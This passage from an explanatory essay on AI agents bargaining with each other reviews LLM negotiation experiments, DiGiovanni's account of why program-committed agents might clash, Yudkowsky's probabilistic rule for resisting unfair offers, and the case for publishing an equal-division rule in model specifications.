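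The effect depended on the game. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other games when agents differed in capability. The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords. It measured exploitation against a fair benchmark, which in those two games was the Nash bargaining solution. If the accords and the treaties are much the same game, the result may depend on the version of the experiment or on how the researchers measured the effect.

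A weaker agent can come out ahead even when a stronger partner takes the bigger share. Suppose two weak agents create $80 of value and split it equally, getting $40 each. If a stronger agent raises the total to $100 and takes $58, its weaker partner gets $42. If the stronger agent takes $65, its partner gets $35 and would have done better with another weak agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that nobody ends up worse off.

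Liang and Xu found a similar advantage between models from the same developer. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% of the gains when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini kept only 47.7% when it sold to GPT-5.2. Across developers, capability was a poor guide to how much a model kept. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27.3% when it sold to the other two flagships. *The Illusion of Rationality* nevertheless reports that more advanced models tended to earn more.

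Knowing what the other side wants doesn't explain the advantage, at least for the models that Cosentino and colleagues tested. They gave some agents a ranked summary of their partner's priorities and scored each agreement for each agent from 0 (equal to walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal). When only the seller had the summary, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The informed sellers understood the buyers' priorities well but used this knowledge mainly to accommodate the buyers.

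Sellers conceded more than information could explain. When the two sides wanted different versions of features such as the interior or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price. Sellers made these concessions without asking for anything in return, so buyers didn't need to outwit them.

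All of these agents could talk to their partners. The one-shot demand game has no talking, so a stronger partner can't talk an agent out of asking for 50. The results therefore provide little evidence about that game.

### Why advanced agents might still clash

Future agents may be able to prove to each other how they will bargain, which today's purchasing agents mostly can't do. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two such agents, Alice and Bob. Before they bargain, each commits to a program that takes information about the other's program and decides what to demand. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

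Two agents with these abilities might still clash. DiGiovanni explains why in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, which considers three ways for Bob to make his demand fit Alice's.

Bob could find out what Alice's program will demand before choosing his own program. But Alice can foresee this and set her program to demand more if Bob looked first, because an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt.

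Bob could instead choose his program without looking at Alice's, and have it lower its demand whenever the two demands would clash. Alice can respond again by having her program demand more from any program that lowers its demand this way.

Suppose Bob can either insist on 50 or have his program fall back to 40. With the fallback, he expects Alice to ask for 60, so he gets 40. Without it, he thinks there is an 85% chance that she will ask for 50, so insisting is worth 42.5 to him on average. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will fall back, so asking for 60 is worth 54 to her on average, compared with 50 from asking for half. Given these beliefs, it is sensible for Bob to insist on 50 and for Alice to ask for 60, but together these choices leave both with nothing.

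Bob's last hope is that he and Alice reason so similarly that they will make compatible demands without either adapting to the other. DiGiovanni thinks that rational agents probably fall into several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster can use their similarity to predict each other accurately.

The opposing view is that all agents capable enough for high-stakes bargaining will come to make decisions in the same way. Each agent would then see that if it chooses a fair demand, its partner will too, because they reason alike. This view applies the symmetry argument for equal splits to programs.

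DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a theory of how to decide and still reach different decisions. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when the full calculation is too hard. Past behaviour may not help much, because an agent's beliefs about others change over time and the earlier games may have had lower stakes.

He doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable or that risking them is always rational. Elsewhere he acknowledges that greedy demands are generally riskier than fair ones, because a wider range of agents will accept a symmetric split.

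Some evidence suggests that current models fall into clusters. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za and colleagues found that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. They also used five to ten test scenarios to forecast a model's behaviour, and these forecasts explained on average about half of the variation in new cases. Outsiders can therefore predict these models to some extent, but not nearly well enough to rule out a clash.

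DiGiovanni's argument seems strongest for complicated disputes, where agents could disagree about which division is symmetric. When two agents have interchangeable positions and 100 dollars to divide, many ways of reasoning lead to 50 each. They could still clash if one expects the other to back down.

### Accepting a bad offer some of the time

An agent that sees an offer before answering has more choices than one in the silent game. If it accepts every offer, proposers will keep almost everything, but if it rejects everything below half, it gets nothing from a partner who honestly thinks a 60–40 split is fair.

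In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggested accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. The other side then gains nothing by exaggerating what it deserves.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma with four rounds. Two players who always cooperate get 12 points each, and two who always defect get 8 each. If you think 12 each is fair and the other player will only agree to a deal that gives you 9 and them 14, you should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8. But you could accept a deal that gives you 10 and them 11, because the other player would still get less than the 12 they would have got from the fair deal.

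A commenter on the post pointed out that accepting unfair deals only some of the time has a similar effect, and Yudkowsky has since described a rule like this. Suppose a proposer offers you 40 dollars out of 100 and keeps 60. If you accept with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer averages slightly less than the 50 dollars it would get by offering you half.

If the proposer wants to keep *k* dollars, you accept with a probability just under 50/*k*. The table shows roughly what each side would average.

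| Offer to you | Proposer keeps if you accept | You accept just under | Your average | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 91% | 41 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 83% | 33 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 71% | 21 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 56% | 6 | 50 |

The rule is milder than refusing every unequal offer, but it still costs you money. If a proposer always offers 40 dollars and ignores how you respond, you lose one deal in six and average 33 dollars instead of the 40 you would get by accepting every time. The loss is justified only if your refusals make other proposers offer more, so those proposers need to know the rule or be able to learn it.

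A single random choice must also cover the whole negotiation. If the proposer can repeat a rejected offer once and you make a fresh random choice each time, you will reject both offers with a probability of only 1/36. The proposer then averages about 58 dollars, so a greedy offer again earns more than an equal split. A company using this rule would need to draw one random number per deal and have the agent stick to it.

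Yudkowsky notes that you also have to consider the other side's alternatives. If the proposer can earn 30 dollars elsewhere when you refuse, then accepting its 60–40 offer 5/6 of the time gives it 55 on average. To bring this down to 50, you can accept at most two-thirds of the time. But an agent that splits the gain from a deal equally would say such a proposer deserves 65 dollars, so its offer to keep 60 was generous. The rule enforces whatever definition of fairness you put into it, and Yudkowsky explicitly leaves open how to find the right one.

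Honest disagreement therefore costs money too. Another commenter suggested reducing this cost by giving each side the amount that the other thinks it deserves. If you think 50–50 is fair and your partner thinks it should get 60 and you should get 40, you get 40 and your partner gets 50. Both of you do at least as well as under the random rule, and only 10 dollars is wasted.

The drawback is that your opinion then affects only your partner's payoff. You could say that your partner deserves 20 dollars without losing anything yourself, so threats are easy to make. Under Yudkowsky's version, an agent that asks for too much reduces its own payoff. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised his idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

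The random rule works poorly in the silent demand game, where the agent must choose before seeing its partner's demand. It could ask for 40 in just under 5/6 of games and 50 in the rest, which would still make a demand of 60 unprofitable. But it would then average only about 42 dollars with partners who ask for half, so always asking for 50 is better if most partners also ask for 50.

### Giving way only to partners who haven't taken advantage

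DiGiovanni describes another answer to the problem of backing down, called a renegotiation program. Bob's program changes its behaviour after a clash only if Alice's program would have made the same demand of a version of Bob's program that never renegotiates. If Alice raised her demand because Bob's program could renegotiate, Bob's program does not change its behaviour.

Suppose Alice would have asked for 60 and Bob for 50 even if renegotiation were impossible. Both could then switch to a less damaging form of disagreement, and neither would have invited the other's demand by making a concession. But if Alice would normally have asked for 50 and asks for 60 because Bob can renegotiate, Bob's program treats her as it would if it couldn't renegotiate.

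This requires each agent to check what the other would have done in a situation that never happened. Two agents that can read each other's programs might be able to do this, but a purchasing agent that sees only a supplier's messages can't.

### Instructions and checks

Companies can use simpler defences with today's models, such as instructing an agent to ask for something in return for every concession. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by making both agents name something to give up and something to ask for before each offer. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The agreements they reached were no more efficient, and the seller's average score rose from 0.440 to 0.463, which is within the margin of error.

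Telling an agent to be patient has a larger effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each side each round. In games between different developers' flagship models, buyers got 80.6% of the gains when they were much more patient than the sellers, and 46.1% when the sellers were much more patient. That difference of about 35 points exceeded any effect of swapping which model bought and which sold.

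A company could tell its agent to act as if delay cost less than it does. When delay was fairly costly, understating its cost was the best setting for seven of the nine models as sellers, but for only three of the nine as buyers. The researchers changed the setting on one side at a time, and the partner took the stated patience as fact. If every company exaggerated its patience, partners would have reason to doubt such claims, and negotiations could take longer.

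Checking the final contract is a simpler safeguard. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any deal that would lose money, but the cheapest model from each developer still reached such deals in 19.2% of negotiations on average, and GPT-4o mini did so in 36.2%. The flagship models never did when they negotiated with copies of themselves. A small program outside the model can compare the contract with the profit from walking away and block it if it pays less. This stops the worst concessions, but it would still allow a deal that gave the company $1 and its partner $99.

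### Publishing a rule of equal division

DiGiovanni suggests that developers could put strong norms of impartiality or symmetry into a model's specification, a document that describes how it should behave. Outsiders would need to be able to audit the specification. He lists this as a partial commitment because it restricts how a model bargains without fixing everything it will do.

For the silent demand game, the rule could be very short: if the parties have interchangeable positions and can divide the sum freely, ask for half. Publishing it would raise the share of partners who ask for half. If 70% of partners ask for 50 out of 100 and the rest ask for 60, asking for 50 earns 35 on average, so an agent does better by asking for 40, which it is sure to get. If publishing the rule raises the share asking for 50 to 85%, asking for 50 earns 42.5 on average and becomes the better choice, even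 though the other 15% still ask for 60.

The rule is also safe to publish, because a partner who knows that a model always asks for 50 can do no better than ask for 50. If the published policy were to ask for 40 to avoid clashes, partners would learn to ask for 60. They would learn the same from a policy of asking for half but backing down after a clash, so the specification would also have to set out when, if ever, the model gives way.

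A model that follows the rule would still earn less against some partners. If a partner predictably asks for 36 dollars, the model gives up the extra 14 dollars that a model without the rule could take. If a partner insists on 60, the model gets nothing. Customers might prefer an agent that exploits the first partner and accommodates the second, so a developer that publishes the rule has to accept losing some customers.

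A published sentence also doesn't show how a model behaves, because training may fail to produce the behaviour it describes and a company can tell its agent to ignore it. Auditors would have to test the model that companies use, with realistic instructions and against partners that push for more than half. They would need to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model, and partners would need a way to confirm they were dealing with the version that had passed.

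The hardest part of the specification to write would be the definition of an equal split. A rule that always halves the money would let a partner shrink the total by inventing costs. A rule that halves the gain would let a partner exaggerate what it could earn elsewhere. The specification would therefore have to define what the model counts, which deductions it allows and what proof it requires. If two developers made different choices, their models could each follow their own published rule and still disagree about what an equal split is.
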